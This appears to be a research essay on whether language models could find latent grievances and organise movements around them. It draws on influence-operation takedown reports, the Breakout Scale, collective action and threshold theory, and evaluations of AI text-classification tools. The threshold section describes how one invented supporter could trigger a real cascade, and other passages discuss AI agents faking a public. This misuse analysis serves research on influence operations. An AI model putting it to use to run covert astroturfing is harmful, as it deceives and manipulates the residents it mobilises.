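# Can language models design political movements around latent grievances?

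## What it would mean for a model to design a movement

A political movement is sustained collective action by real people towards a political goal. Movements often grow out of complaints, but somebody has to organise them. This means noticing how many people share the complaint, explaining who could put it right, choosing a date, booking a hall, and bringing people back after the first attempt fails. Unions, parties, churches and individuals have long done this work. Whether a language model could do it for a complaint that nobody has yet organised around depends largely on which part of the work is meant.

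A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies then train it further to follow instructions, and most people know the result through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out many steps by itself, such as searching the web, sending an email, reading the reply and choosing what to do next. The difference matters because a model can write a plan on its own, but carrying out the plan mostly requires actions other than producing text.

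### Five steps and a late bus

Suppose that the evening buses in a town run late. A care worker complains that her employer docks her pay when she arrives late, a father complains that his daughter misses football practice, and a pensioner complains that he had to rebook a hospital appointment. They have never met, and none of them knows that the late buses affect the others too. Their shared complaint is a latent grievance, meaning one that many people have but have not yet voiced together or organised around. It need not be secret, and all three may grumble about it every day.

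To make a movement out of this, a model would first have to find the grievance. It would have to work out from forum posts, letters to the local paper and timetable records that the three complaints have one source, that many other people share the complaint, and that no group has already taken it up.

The next step is framing, which means presenting a complaint with a cause, someone to blame and something to do about it. "The buses are always late" has none of these. A framed version might be that the council's contract lets the bus company skip evening services without a penalty, that the transport committee agreed to this, and that residents can speak at the March meeting on renewing the contract.

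The third step is planning the campaign, which means deciding whom to approach first, what to ask of them, in what order and by when, and what to do if the committee postpones the vote. Someone then has to carry out the plan by writing leaflets, booking the hall, replacing a speaker who drops out and answering questions from forty people. An agent could do some of this, but other parts require someone to be physically present, such as handing out leaflets at the bus stop.

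The last step is getting real people to act and keep acting, because even a well-planned campaign isn't a movement without them. In the town's case, sixty residents might come to the March meeting, and forty-five of them might return in April after the committee defers its decision.

*AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also divides campaigns into stages. The operator studies the audience, builds accounts and personas, produces content, amplifies it, and draws unwitting users into sustained arguments. The final stage is changing people's minds or mobilising them to act. These stages overlap heavily with the five steps, but CSET's operator studies an audience in order to manipulate it and spread disinformation, whereas the bus campaign needs no false claims or fake residents. The five steps describe both honest and manipulative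 organising, which is useful because a model that could do one could presumably do much of the other.

### When the organiser hides

Much of the evidence on models and politics concerns campaigns with a concealed organiser, and the field has several overlapping words for these.

Astroturfing is disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. The word comes from a brand of synthetic grass. According to Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen received a flood of letters in 1985 against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, and remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf. Scholars have not settled on a definition. Alloing and colleagues suggest separating whether the sponsor is open about its role from whether the people taking part are who they appear to be. Their example of a hidden sponsor with a real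 public is Friends of Glass, which presents itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles but is run by a public relations agency for the bottle manufacturers' lobby.

The same thing could happen in the invented town. A rival coach firm that wants the contract might secretly pay for the leaflets and the hall. The sixty residents would still be real and angry, and the buses would still be late. A movement can therefore have real members and a true grievance even when a hidden organiser is exploiting them.

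An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it, though AI companies define the term slightly differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) includes concealment in its definition, meaning that the operators do not reveal their true identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) emphasises the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence. It treats a concealed sponsor as typical, so an operation with a visible sponsor could in principle qualify.

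Woolley and Howard (2017), in *Computational Propaganda Worldwide*, define computational propaganda as the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to deliberately spread misleading information over social media. The bots they describe are programs for simple, repetitive tasks, and a handful of people could use many of them to give a false impression of wide agreement (synthetic consensus, in later terminology). The literature review *Bots and Computational Propaganda* lists "information operations" and "online astroturfing" among the other names that researchers give to much the same activity. The definition is mostly about distribution, since a bot that reposts a slogan doesn't choose the slogan or the grievance behind it.

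### What "from scratch" requires

A model designs a movement from scratch only if the model, rather than its user, identifies the issue and draws up the plan. The user can still supply the name of the town, a collection of texts to read, and even a broad aim such as getting more residents involved in local politics. But if the user names the buses as the issue, or suggests packing the March meeting, the test no longer measures design from scratch.

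Writing posts on an issue that someone has already chosen therefore fails the test, however good the posts are. In one operation that Anthropic describes, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic supplied the topic and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts. Such production work can matter a lot in practice because it is expensive, but a person still finds the issue and does most of the planning.

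Some cases are harder to classify. A user who lists ten local issues and asks which is the most promising has already done most of the search. A model that answers "buses" for every town hasn't found anything, because late buses are a safe guess almost anywhere. A tester would want to see a different answer for a town where the buses run on time. If a residents' group started a petition about the issue last year, the model may have retrieved a grievance that is no longer latent. It is also unclear who designed the plan when the user rejects three versions and rewrites the fourth. Without a record of who contributed what, an outsider looking at the finished campaign can't tell whether it meets the test.

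### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than without it. Anthropic uses the term in its account of cyberattacks, where it compares the harm attackers did with AI to the harm they would have done without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. For the bus campaign, speed might mean writing a plan in an afternoon instead of a month, scale might mean one volunteer covering six towns, and depth might mean reading the contract, which no one had done before.

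Nobody can observe the campaign that the same volunteer would have run without the model. Researchers can instead give the model to some volunteers at random and withhold it from others, but they must then decide what the second group may use. Volunteers with a search engine and a good handbook on organising will do much better than volunteers with nothing, so the measured uplift from the model will be smaller.

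The size of the uplift a model gives an organiser is not evidence of whether the model designed the movement, or could have. A veteran organiser who would have filled the hall anyway might gain almost nothing from a model that could do every step by itself, while a shy newcomer might gain a great deal from one that only tidies up her leaflets.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover an influence operation can rarely find out whether it changed anyone's mind, but they can see how far it spread. *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper by the investigator Ben Nimmo, sorts operations into six categories by how many platforms carry their content and how many communities it reaches. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The table illustrates his criteria with a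 secret campaign by the rival coach firm.

| Category | Nimmo's criterion | The coach firm's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Fake residents post in one neighbourhood group, and nobody passes the posts on |
| 2 | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The posts also reach a parents' group and a pensioners' group on the same site |
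| 3 | Several communities across several social media platforms | Parents, pensioners and commuters share the posts on three different sites |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | The local paper quotes a fake resident as a real one |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it | A candidate for mayor repeats the story |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council cancels the contract because of the story |

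In a later essay for a compendium by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Nimmo stresses that the scale measures potential impact. Low exposure is a sign of failure, because people cannot respond to content they never see, but exposure alone does not prove success. A long-running operation gets a category for each moment, since its impact can rise and fall, and the rating can change as new evidence comes in. An operation can reach the top category by posing a credible risk of a real-world effect, for instance by calling two hostile groups to protest at the same place and time. A vague threat from someone with no apparent ability to carry it out does not count.

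The Breakout Scale appeals to analysts partly because they can use it without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains. This is also its main weakness for studying movements, because the fifth step consists of a change in behaviour. On Nimmo's criteria, an operation reaches Category Six if a member of parliament demands a ban on an organisation because of a false story, even if nobody has joined anything. A hidden organiser, however, could recruit sixty committed people through patient private conversation and stay near the bottom of the scale until the council reacted. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly objects that the scale suits operations that seek virality but works less well for those that build relationships or settle into a community.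 *Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) presents two alternatives, the Impact-Risk Index and the Response-Impact Framework. The Breakout Scale remains the common standard, and both Anthropic and OpenAI rate operations on it, although its ratings don't show who thought of the campaign.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Theories of collective action explain why most grievances never turn into movements. They describe what any organiser, human or model, has to get right, but they don't show whether a model can do it.

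Researchers can check the first step by comparing a model's reading of public text with survey findings. Public text is limited evidence because only some of the people affected by a grievance post about it, and posting takes little effort. ISD's *A Field Guide for Assessing Chances of Online to Offline Mobilization* warns that standalone posts give little information about whether large protests will follow. It advises analysts to look at whether the communities most likely to react are discussing mobilisation, and at what those communities have done before.

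Experiments on people provide evidence about framing and, to some extent, action. If researchers randomly assign who reads an AI-written message, they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the message. But the researchers usually choose the issue, and they usually stop measuring long before anyone could distinguish a movement from a passing mood. Simulations can run much longer, and AI agents can take a campaign through all five steps in an artificial population whose residents are also models. It is an open question whether real people would behave the same way.

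Takedown reports, in which companies describe operations they have found and shut down, cover real operators with real aims, but no single company sees a whole operation. Anthropic can see someone plan a campaign and write its material, but not what happens after the campaign goes live, whereas a social media company usually notices an operation only once its content is circulating. The reports also leave out operators who escape notice, and Anthropic picks its cases for being notable or new, so counting them would not show how common any kind of operation is.

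The fifth step is easiest to see in field records, such as court files and journalists' investigations, which show real people turning out for an organiser whose identity they did not know. In the older cases that organiser was human, so the records show what hidden organising can do, but whether a model can do it needs separate evidence. There is little research on how influence operations affect beliefs, votes or political violence. An older review, the Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, calls this research limited and scattered.

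Capability tests come closest to measuring whether a model can design a movement from scratch. A tester can give a model a town but no issue, ask it to plan a movement there, and grade the plan. The tester is still judging a document, however, and a plan that impresses experts may not attract supporters. Refusal tests count how often a model declines such requests, but a refusal is not evidence of whether the model could have fulfilled the request.

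The studies of individual steps used different models, issues and populations, so their results cannot be combined to show how often a model would complete all five. If a model succeeded at each step four times in five, and success at one step had no bearing on the next, it would complete all five about one time in three. But the steps do affect each other. A badly chosen grievance spoils everything after it, and a well-chosen one makes the rest easier, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A study of all five steps at once would have to let a model choose a grievance in a real town and organise the residents around it, and if the residents did not know, the study would itself be an influence operation.

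## Theory: what a movement needs besides a grievance

Most towns have a grievance like the late buses, but few have a movement about it. The economist Mancur Olson offered the best-known explanation in 1965. If the council fixes the timetable, the care worker will get to work on time whether or not she went to the meeting. Going would take up her evening, and her one voice probably won't decide the vote, so she does better to stay at home and let others go, which economists call free-riding. If everyone reasons this way, nobody goes, even though the whole town wants the timetable fixed.

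People still march and strike. The main theories differ on what leads them to do so, besides a grievance, and therefore on how much a language model could do to build a movement.

### Feeling cheated

Large historical studies have found only a weak link between material conditions and unrest, according to *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008). People seem to judge their situation by comparison. In a 1949 study of American soldiers, military policemen who were promoted slowly were more satisfied than airmen who were promoted quickly, apparently because the policemen didn't compare themselves with airmen.

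In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr based a theory of rebellion on relative deprivation, which he defined as a gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they believe they can get. He argued that the potential for political violence grows as the gap widens and more people feel it. On this view, an organiser can activate a latent grievance by giving people a comparison. For example, passengers who have put up with late buses for years may feel cheated once they learn that the next town's buses cost the same and run on time.

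Critics in the 1970s replied that almost every society contains plenty of injustice almost all the time, so injustice alone can't explain why protest breaks out in a particular town or year.

### Organisations and frames

In their resource mobilisation theory, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that if grievances are everywhere, whether a movement forms depends on whether somebody has the money, staff, volunteers and contacts to organise around them. They added that organisers can define or even create the grievance themselves. If they are right, finding a grievance is the easy step, and a model that does it very well helps an organiser only a little.

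The theory explains organisations better than the people who join them. Van Zomeren and colleagues observe that research on resources moved away from studying what individuals feel and want. The theory also doesn't easily explain protests that erupt within days of an event, before anyone has raised money or hired staff.

In the 1980s David Snow and Robert Benford, also sociologists, emphasized framing. A frame in their sense has to diagnose the problem, propose a remedy and give people a reason to act themselves. The third is easy to overlook. Residents may accept that the contract lets the bus company skip services, and that the committee could change it, and still leave the matter to someone else. Telling them that the next contract will run for eight years might persuade some of them to turn out in March.

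The strong version of framing theory holds that the same complaint can produce a movement when framed one way and none when framed another. Researchers often call a frame "resonant" because the movement that used it grew, and then explain the growth by the resonance. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would have to predict which of several frames will bring people out, and then check. Still, framing theory gives a language model more to do than the other theories, since frames are largely made of words.

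### Opinions that people hide

Some grievances stay latent because people are afraid to voice them. Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or political pressure. The economist Timur Kuran used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain revolutions that hardly anyone saw coming. People who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. A slight rise in the opposition's apparent size, perhaps from some trivial event, can then persuade a few people to speak out, which makes it look larger and persuades more. Kuran also applied the theory to the fall of several communist governments in Eastern Europe in late 1989, which surprised both their opponents and their leaders. He told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer personally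 for it. That would help explain why they stop so quickly once it seems safe.

The difficulty is again hindsight. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that scholars have mostly studied such movements after they had grown large and succeeded. After a revolution, people's memories of what they used to believe are also unreliable. If widespread anger stays hidden and no movement forms, the country looks much like a contented one.

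Researchers can measure hidden opinion in advance, at least roughly. Cantoni and colleagues used list experiments on students in Hong Kong. In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The difference in average count between lists with and without a sensitive statement gives the share of people who agree with it. Asked directly, about 22% of the students supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights. The list estimate was 17 percentage points higher. On independence for Hong Kong, a fairly extreme position, the two methods showed no significant difference. So the students hid their support for violence but were frank about independence, and it would have been hard for an outsider to guess which opinion they would hide.

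A model that looks for grievances in public text may miss the ones in Kuran's theory, because people have taken care not to write them down. Complaints about the late buses are easier to find, since nobody is afraid to make them.

### A crowd of one hundred

Kuran's account depends on people reacting to how many others act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out how delicate such reactions can be. He gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The threshold sums up everything that bears on the decision, including anger, fear and what the neighbours will think. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else does.

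Let r(t) be the share of a crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current turnout will have joined by time t + 1, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). Turnout stops changing when it reaches a value r at which F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker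 among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

The arithmetic is the same if the hundred people are residents deciding whether to sign a public list for the March meeting. In the second crowd, one resident has signed and the next two are each waiting to see two names. If an organiser adds one invented name and everybody believes it, the list shows two names and both waiting residents sign. That makes three real names, which is enough for the resident with threshold 3, and the rest follow until all 100 have signed. The organiser could quietly delete the invented name as soon as the two waiting residents had signed, and the rest would still follow.

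In theory, then, a small deception can produce a large and real turnout. But a planner could not count on it, because Granovetter says people's thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before they act, and a person's threshold may differ from one event to the next. If everyone who had not yet signed had needed to see at least twelve names, one invented name would have achieved nothing, and the organiser would have needed at least eleven. The organiser could not tell the two cases apart beforehand, because the list has one name on it in both.

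Chance makes things worse. Granovetter imagines a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, and draws crowds of 100 from it at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. Another 14% have exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none. If we carry the same calculation through, everyone joins in only about 3 crowds in 100. Adding one fake participant whom everybody believes raises that to only about 9 in 100.

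A planner also could not predict how many people would join from their average willingness, even if a survey measured that average exactly. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. In one of his examples, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation (how widely they spread around the average) is below about 12.2, at most around six people join. Just above that value, almost everyone does.

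People also pay more attention to friends than to strangers. Granovetter takes someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. If everyone counts equally, this person stays out. But if they have 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and each friend counts double, the joiners weigh 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with the even spread of thresholds, the cascade usually broke down, most often leaving a single rioter. In the crowd with the gap at 1, friendships sometimes led others to join, but the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people. An invented resident has no friends in town, so they presumably influence people less than a real one would.

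A planner might learn about thresholds from past behaviour. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first took up family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds varied with the women's circumstances, then predicted what would happen in the other five. The threshold model beat ordinary methods by a wide margin when his equations explained more than half the variation in thresholds, but did worse than those methods when the equations explained less. Some of his data could not have existed before the events he was predicting. A latent grievance is even harder to plan around, because nobody has acted on it yet and there is no order of joining to study.

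### What goes with taking part

Thresholds combine all of a person's reasons into one number. Van Zomeren and colleagues examined three of those reasons in a meta-analysis of 182 samples: a sense of injustice, a sense of efficacy (the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together) and identity, meaning how strongly people feel they belong to the group.

The table gives the average correlation of each factor with collective action. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and psychologists conventionally call .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. An incidental disadvantage comes from a particular issue or event, such as a rise in tuition fees, while a structural one is built into society, like the position of many ethnic minorities.

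| Predictor | All studies | Intention to act | Behaviour | Incidental disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .36 | .21 | .41 | .28 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .36 | .25 | .39 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .37 | .30 | .40 | .39 |

All three factors matter, but none matters enormously. The correlations are weaker when researchers measure behaviour instead of intentions, and the drop is largest for injustice. Squaring the correlations with behaviour shows that a sense of injustice accounts for about 4% of the variation, and identity for 9%. These measures of behaviour include people's own reports of what they had done, and they count signing a petition as collective action. Few of the studies could show much about whether people kept taking part.

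Feelings of anger and resentment predicted collective action better than the judgement that something is unfair, with average correlations of .49 and .34. Identifying with a movement, or as an activist, also predicted action better (.43) than identifying with the disadvantaged group (.34). In the 27 samples that measured identity, injustice and efficacy together, the best-fitting model was one in which identity encouraged action directly and also strengthened people's sense of injustice and efficacy.

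In the meta-analysis, the correlations did not differ significantly between studies that allowed causal conclusions and those that did not, so the causal order is probably right, at least in part. A later meta-analysis by Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) covered 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added moral conviction as a fourth motive.

The town's bus contract is an incidental disadvantage, the kind for which injustice and efficacy predict action best, and a good leaflet can address both. But the care worker, the father and the pensioner don't think of themselves as members of a group. Latent grievances almost by definition lack a group identity, and identity is the most reliable predictor of whether people actually act.

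### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Granovetter and Kuran both assume that people are more likely to join a movement when they see others joining. But a person who expects a big crowd may instead free-ride and stay home. Cantoni and colleagues tested which effect held at Hong Kong's annual 1 July pro-democracy march in 2016.

A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants they thought planned to go. Accurate guesses about turnout earned a small bonus. The day before the march, they told two-thirds of the students, chosen at random, the true figure, which was 17%. This raised the expectations of students who had guessed too low and lowered those of students who had guessed too high. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

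Students who learned that they had underestimated how many people planned to march became 2.1 percentage points less likely to march themselves. Those who learned that they had overestimated the number became 6.4 points more likely to march. The decrease is significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, but the evidence for the increase is much stronger. Both effects are large given that only 3% of the students (37 people) marched at all. Among students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who heard the true figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who didn't. Attendance was self-reported, but the march had passed peacefully, and the list experiments suggest that these students were candid about non-violent politics.

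Cantoni and colleagues offer some evidence for three reasons why a smaller crowd would attract people. Students may have felt less needed once enough others were going. They also thought a larger march was more likely to bring a police crackdown. Finally, turning up to a small march is a stronger sign of a person's convictions, which seems to have mattered most to students with strongly anti-authoritarian friends.

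Granovetter allowed for something like this. His simple model requires that further growth never drives out anyone who has joined, but he mentions cautious people who might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90% for fear of reprisals. Cantoni and colleagues expect large numbers to deter people mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests, and to attract them in one-off uprisings that will either topple a dictator or fail. They also cite studies from Russia, Chile and Africa in which online networks, protesting classmates or mobile phones increased turnout. Those studies can't separate the effect of expected numbers from simpler effects, such as people finding out where and when to meet.

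The Hong Kong result implies that an organiser who invents supporters could keep real people at home. Without knowing whether a large expected turnout would draw people to a given protest or deter them, the organiser would not know whether to exaggerate the numbers or play them down.

The students in the experiment were also learning about classmates in general, and probably already knew whether their close friends were going. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) studied the role of social ties in protest, again with Hong Kong students. They gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend one march, and varied how many students in the same subject and year received it. Students whom the incentive had brought to the first march were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed.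 The lasting effect was greatest where more of their fellow students had also received the incentive. Students seem to have returned because of the people they had marched with rather than because they had been persuaded.

### What a text model could bring

If these theories are roughly right, a language model should be most useful for writing frames. It can write twenty versions of the bus complaint, each with a culprit and a remedy, and adapt them for shift workers, parents and pensioners. It can also find the comparison with the next town. It should be able to supply plans too, because handbooks describe organising tactics and committee calendars are public. Resource mobilisation theory suggests that this help is useful because volunteers are short of time for planning and drafting, though it is less useful if the group lacks money or a place to meet.

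One person with a few invented accounts could always easily make support look larger than it was, and the argument that swarms of AI agents could fake a whole public is partly an argument about thresholds. Whether false numbers help depends on facts about the town that the model would not have. But if sixty residents each believe they are the only one who would turn up, they can learn from an honest survey that they are wrong, and the result will hold up if anyone checks it.

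Trust is harder to produce through text. The findings on friends suggest that people respond to an invitation from a colleague in a way they would not respond to one from an unknown account, and that they return because of ties they formed by taking part. A model might earn residents' trust in long private conversations, but the residents would also have to trust each other. The work of organisers is similarly hard to replace. Somebody has to notice that the father has stopped coming and ring him. An agent could make the call, though the father may care who is asking. Russian operators have arranged rallies from abroad, so remote organising is possible, but the people who turned up were locals.

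A movement also needs someone who will take the risk of acting first, which in Granovetter's cascade is a person with a threshold of 0. The care worker who stands up first at the meeting may have to explain herself to her employer the next day. A model has no job to lose and can't be arrested, so seeing it go first wouldn't reassure her. It could search for a resident who is willing to go first or, given a budget, pay someone to do it. That person would then be doing much of the organising, and would probably want to know who was behind the campaign.

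## Measurement studies: how well models read public grievances from text

A model that designs a movement from scratch must first find the grievance, mostly from text. Some ways of reading that text are much harder than others. In the town with the late buses, a model might sort letters to the local paper by whether they mention the buses. It might guess from the care worker's posts how she votes, or estimate what share of residents are unhappy with the service. The hardest task is to read everything the town has written and notice that several separate complaints all come from the late buses. There is much stronger evidence that models can sort letters by topic than that they can find a shared cause like this.

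### Sorting texts under known headings

Some of the best data come from public consultations, in which a government invites comments on a proposal. The British government runs about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then mark which themes each response contains. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, automates both the listing and the marking. The marking is easier to score than the listing, because the complaints have already been named by then.

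Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked its markings and left them unchanged for 60% of the responses. The average F1 score was 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of the right themes that the tool marks) with precision (the share of the tool's marks that are right). If a response complains about late buses and high fares and the tool marks only late buses, recall is 1/2, precision is 1 and F1 is 2/3. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers of the same responses scored 0.81 against each other. The tool's errors made little difference to which complaints ranked highest, since correcting them moved a theme by only about one place on average.

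These reviewers saw the tool's answers before giving their own, and people who check an answer on a screen tend to leave it unchanged. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of the department's own similar tool, which give some idea of how much this matters. In the blind test, researchers and the tool analysed the same responses separately, and F1 was 0.75. In live use, researchers corrected the tool's markings, and F1 was 0.93. The two tests used different sets of responses, so the reviewers' deference probably explains only part of the gap.

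The largest test, in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a consultation on disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and some worked in pairs so that the Incubator could compare reviewers with each other.

| Test | Reviewers saw the tool's answers | Tool against person (F1) | Person against person (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makinson and colleagues, Scottish consultation | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier data) |
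| Incubator for AI, main responses | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Same consultation, campaign responses, first round | Yes | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Same consultation, campaign responses, second round | Yes | 0.86 | Not measured |
| Department for Transport, blind test | No | 0.75 | Not given as F1 |
| Same department, live use | Yes | 0.93 | Not given as F1 |

The campaign responses came through a third-party website and are the closest example of an organised grievance in these data. In the first round, even the human reviewers had low agreement with each other. The tool's score nearly doubled in the second round. The Incubator finds this encouraging, but the reviewers may have become more willing to accept the tool's output.

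Reports on such tools often give the share of all possible markings on which the tool and a human reviewer agree, which makes the tools look more accurate. For the transport tool, this figure was 93% even in the blind test. But most themes are absent from most responses. If a list has fifteen themes and a typical response contains two, a tool that marked nothing would still agree with the reviewer 87% of the time.

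Models can also recognise when a complaint is framed in populist terms, which set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and so give people someone to blame. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues (2025) gave models the same training materials that human coders receive, including scored sample speeches, and asked them to grade political speeches from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (strong populism throughout). GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.97 with the human average and were typically about 0.15 points off. The correlation overstates how well the model did, because the test used only 12 speeches, from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro. Most of the British and Montenegrin ones scored close to zero, so a model could get a high correlation by picking out the few plainly populist speeches. When Jung and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores, the correlation fell to 0.79.

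Once someone has defined a complaint or frame, a good model can find it in ordinary prose about as reliably as a second human reader, and far more cheaply. The Department for Transport has run its tool on 200,000 responses, totalling more than eight million words, and estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the time and cost of a medium-sized consultation. An organiser with a large enough set of complaints would presumably save a similar amount of reading.

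### One person's politics

A person's posts can reveal more together than any single post does. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to guess whether American internet users were Republicans or Democrats. On the debate site Debate.org, 3,511 users had stated their party. On Reddit, the researchers selected about 2,000 well-received commenters from one conservative and one Democratic forum, and used only their comments from other forums. They treated everything a user had written in one forum as one text.

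GPT-4o guessed a Reddit user's party from a single non-political text with an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined all of a user's non-political texts. The best method was to have the model rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, then take a majority vote among only the most confident guesses. On Debate.org the gain was smaller, from 0.62 to 0.69.

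Combining guesses from a user's texts helps because the majority can be right even when some guesses are wrong. If each guess is right 60% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the majority of 25 guesses is right about 85% of the time. The Reddit users averaged 23 texts each. In practice, combining helps less than this because the errors are related. For example, a Democrat who writes like a Republican about trucks may also write like one about fishing.

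On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred people's politics better from some subjects than from others. It scored 0.74 on arguments about religion and 0.69 on arguments about health, but did worse on sport, music and films. Even in subjects like these, some words hinted at a person's politics, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music.

The scores would probably be lower for the general public. Each sample was split evenly between the two parties, every user had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and the models chose between only two answers. Most towns include many people who support neither party or don't care much either way. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

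The method would interest a malicious operator who wanted to profile a population. It is less useful for finding a grievance, because the care worker, the father and the pensioner may share a complaint about the same bus service but vote for three different parties. Combining posts might also help identify grievances, for example when someone mentions a docked hour one week and a cold wait at the depot the next, but Lee and colleagues tested the method only on party affiliation.

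### From flagged posts to a share of the town

An organiser also needs to know how many people share a complaint. Running a classifier over everyone's posts and counting the people it flags can produce a badly wrong count, even when the classifier is fairly good.

Suppose that 10,000 residents post online and 500 of them (5%) hold a particular grievance. A classifier correctly flags 80% of those 500, or 400 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500, or 475 people. It therefore flags 875 people, or 8.75% of residents, when the true figure is 5%. Fewer than half of the people it flags (46%) hold the grievance.

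If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. Let p be the true share, s the share of holders that the classifier catches, and f the share of non-holders that it wrongly flags. The share it reports, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, or 5%.

For a rare complaint, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the corrected share considerably. If the organiser believes that the classifier wrongly flags 4% of non-holders when the real figure is 5%, the corrected share is 6.25% instead of 5%. If the organiser believes 6%, it is 3.7%. To estimate the false-positive rate to within one percentage point, somebody would have to check the classifier's results for about 1,800 people who don't hold the grievance, then repeat the check for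 a town where people write differently. The correction also recovers only the total. It can't identify which 400 of the 875 people flagged hold the grievance, so an organiser who wrote to everyone on the list would mostly be writing to people who don't.

An organiser can't tell from the consultation tools' average F1 score of 0.76 how well a tool would do on a complaint that only a few people have, because F1 depends on how common the complaint is. In the example, 5% of people hold the grievance and the classifier's F1 score is 0.58. If half the town held it, the same classifier with the same error rates would score 0.86, because there would be far fewer non-holders to flag by mistake.

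The Department for Transport reports how common each theme is with a confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses the tool has marked. The interval shows how much the result might have changed with a different but comparable set of responses. It doesn't correct for the tool's errors, because every new sample contains the same ones. In the example above, the interval would be centred near 8.75%.

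The correction adjusts for posts the classifier misreads, but no formula can make up for people missing from the sample. Suppose the town has 100,000 adults, of whom 90,000 post nothing. The 500 residents who hold the grievance and post are 0.5% of the town. If none of the silent residents share the grievance, the true share is 0.5%, and if all of them do, it is 90.5%. The posts would be the same in both cases, and so would the output of a perfect classifier.

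Pollsters often correct for underrepresented groups by weighting. If few pensioners post, each pensioner who does can count for several. This works when posters and non-posters of the same age, sex and income think alike, which is a risky assumption for a latent grievance. People who work evening shifts may have no time to post about evening buses, and some people stay silent to hide their real preferences.

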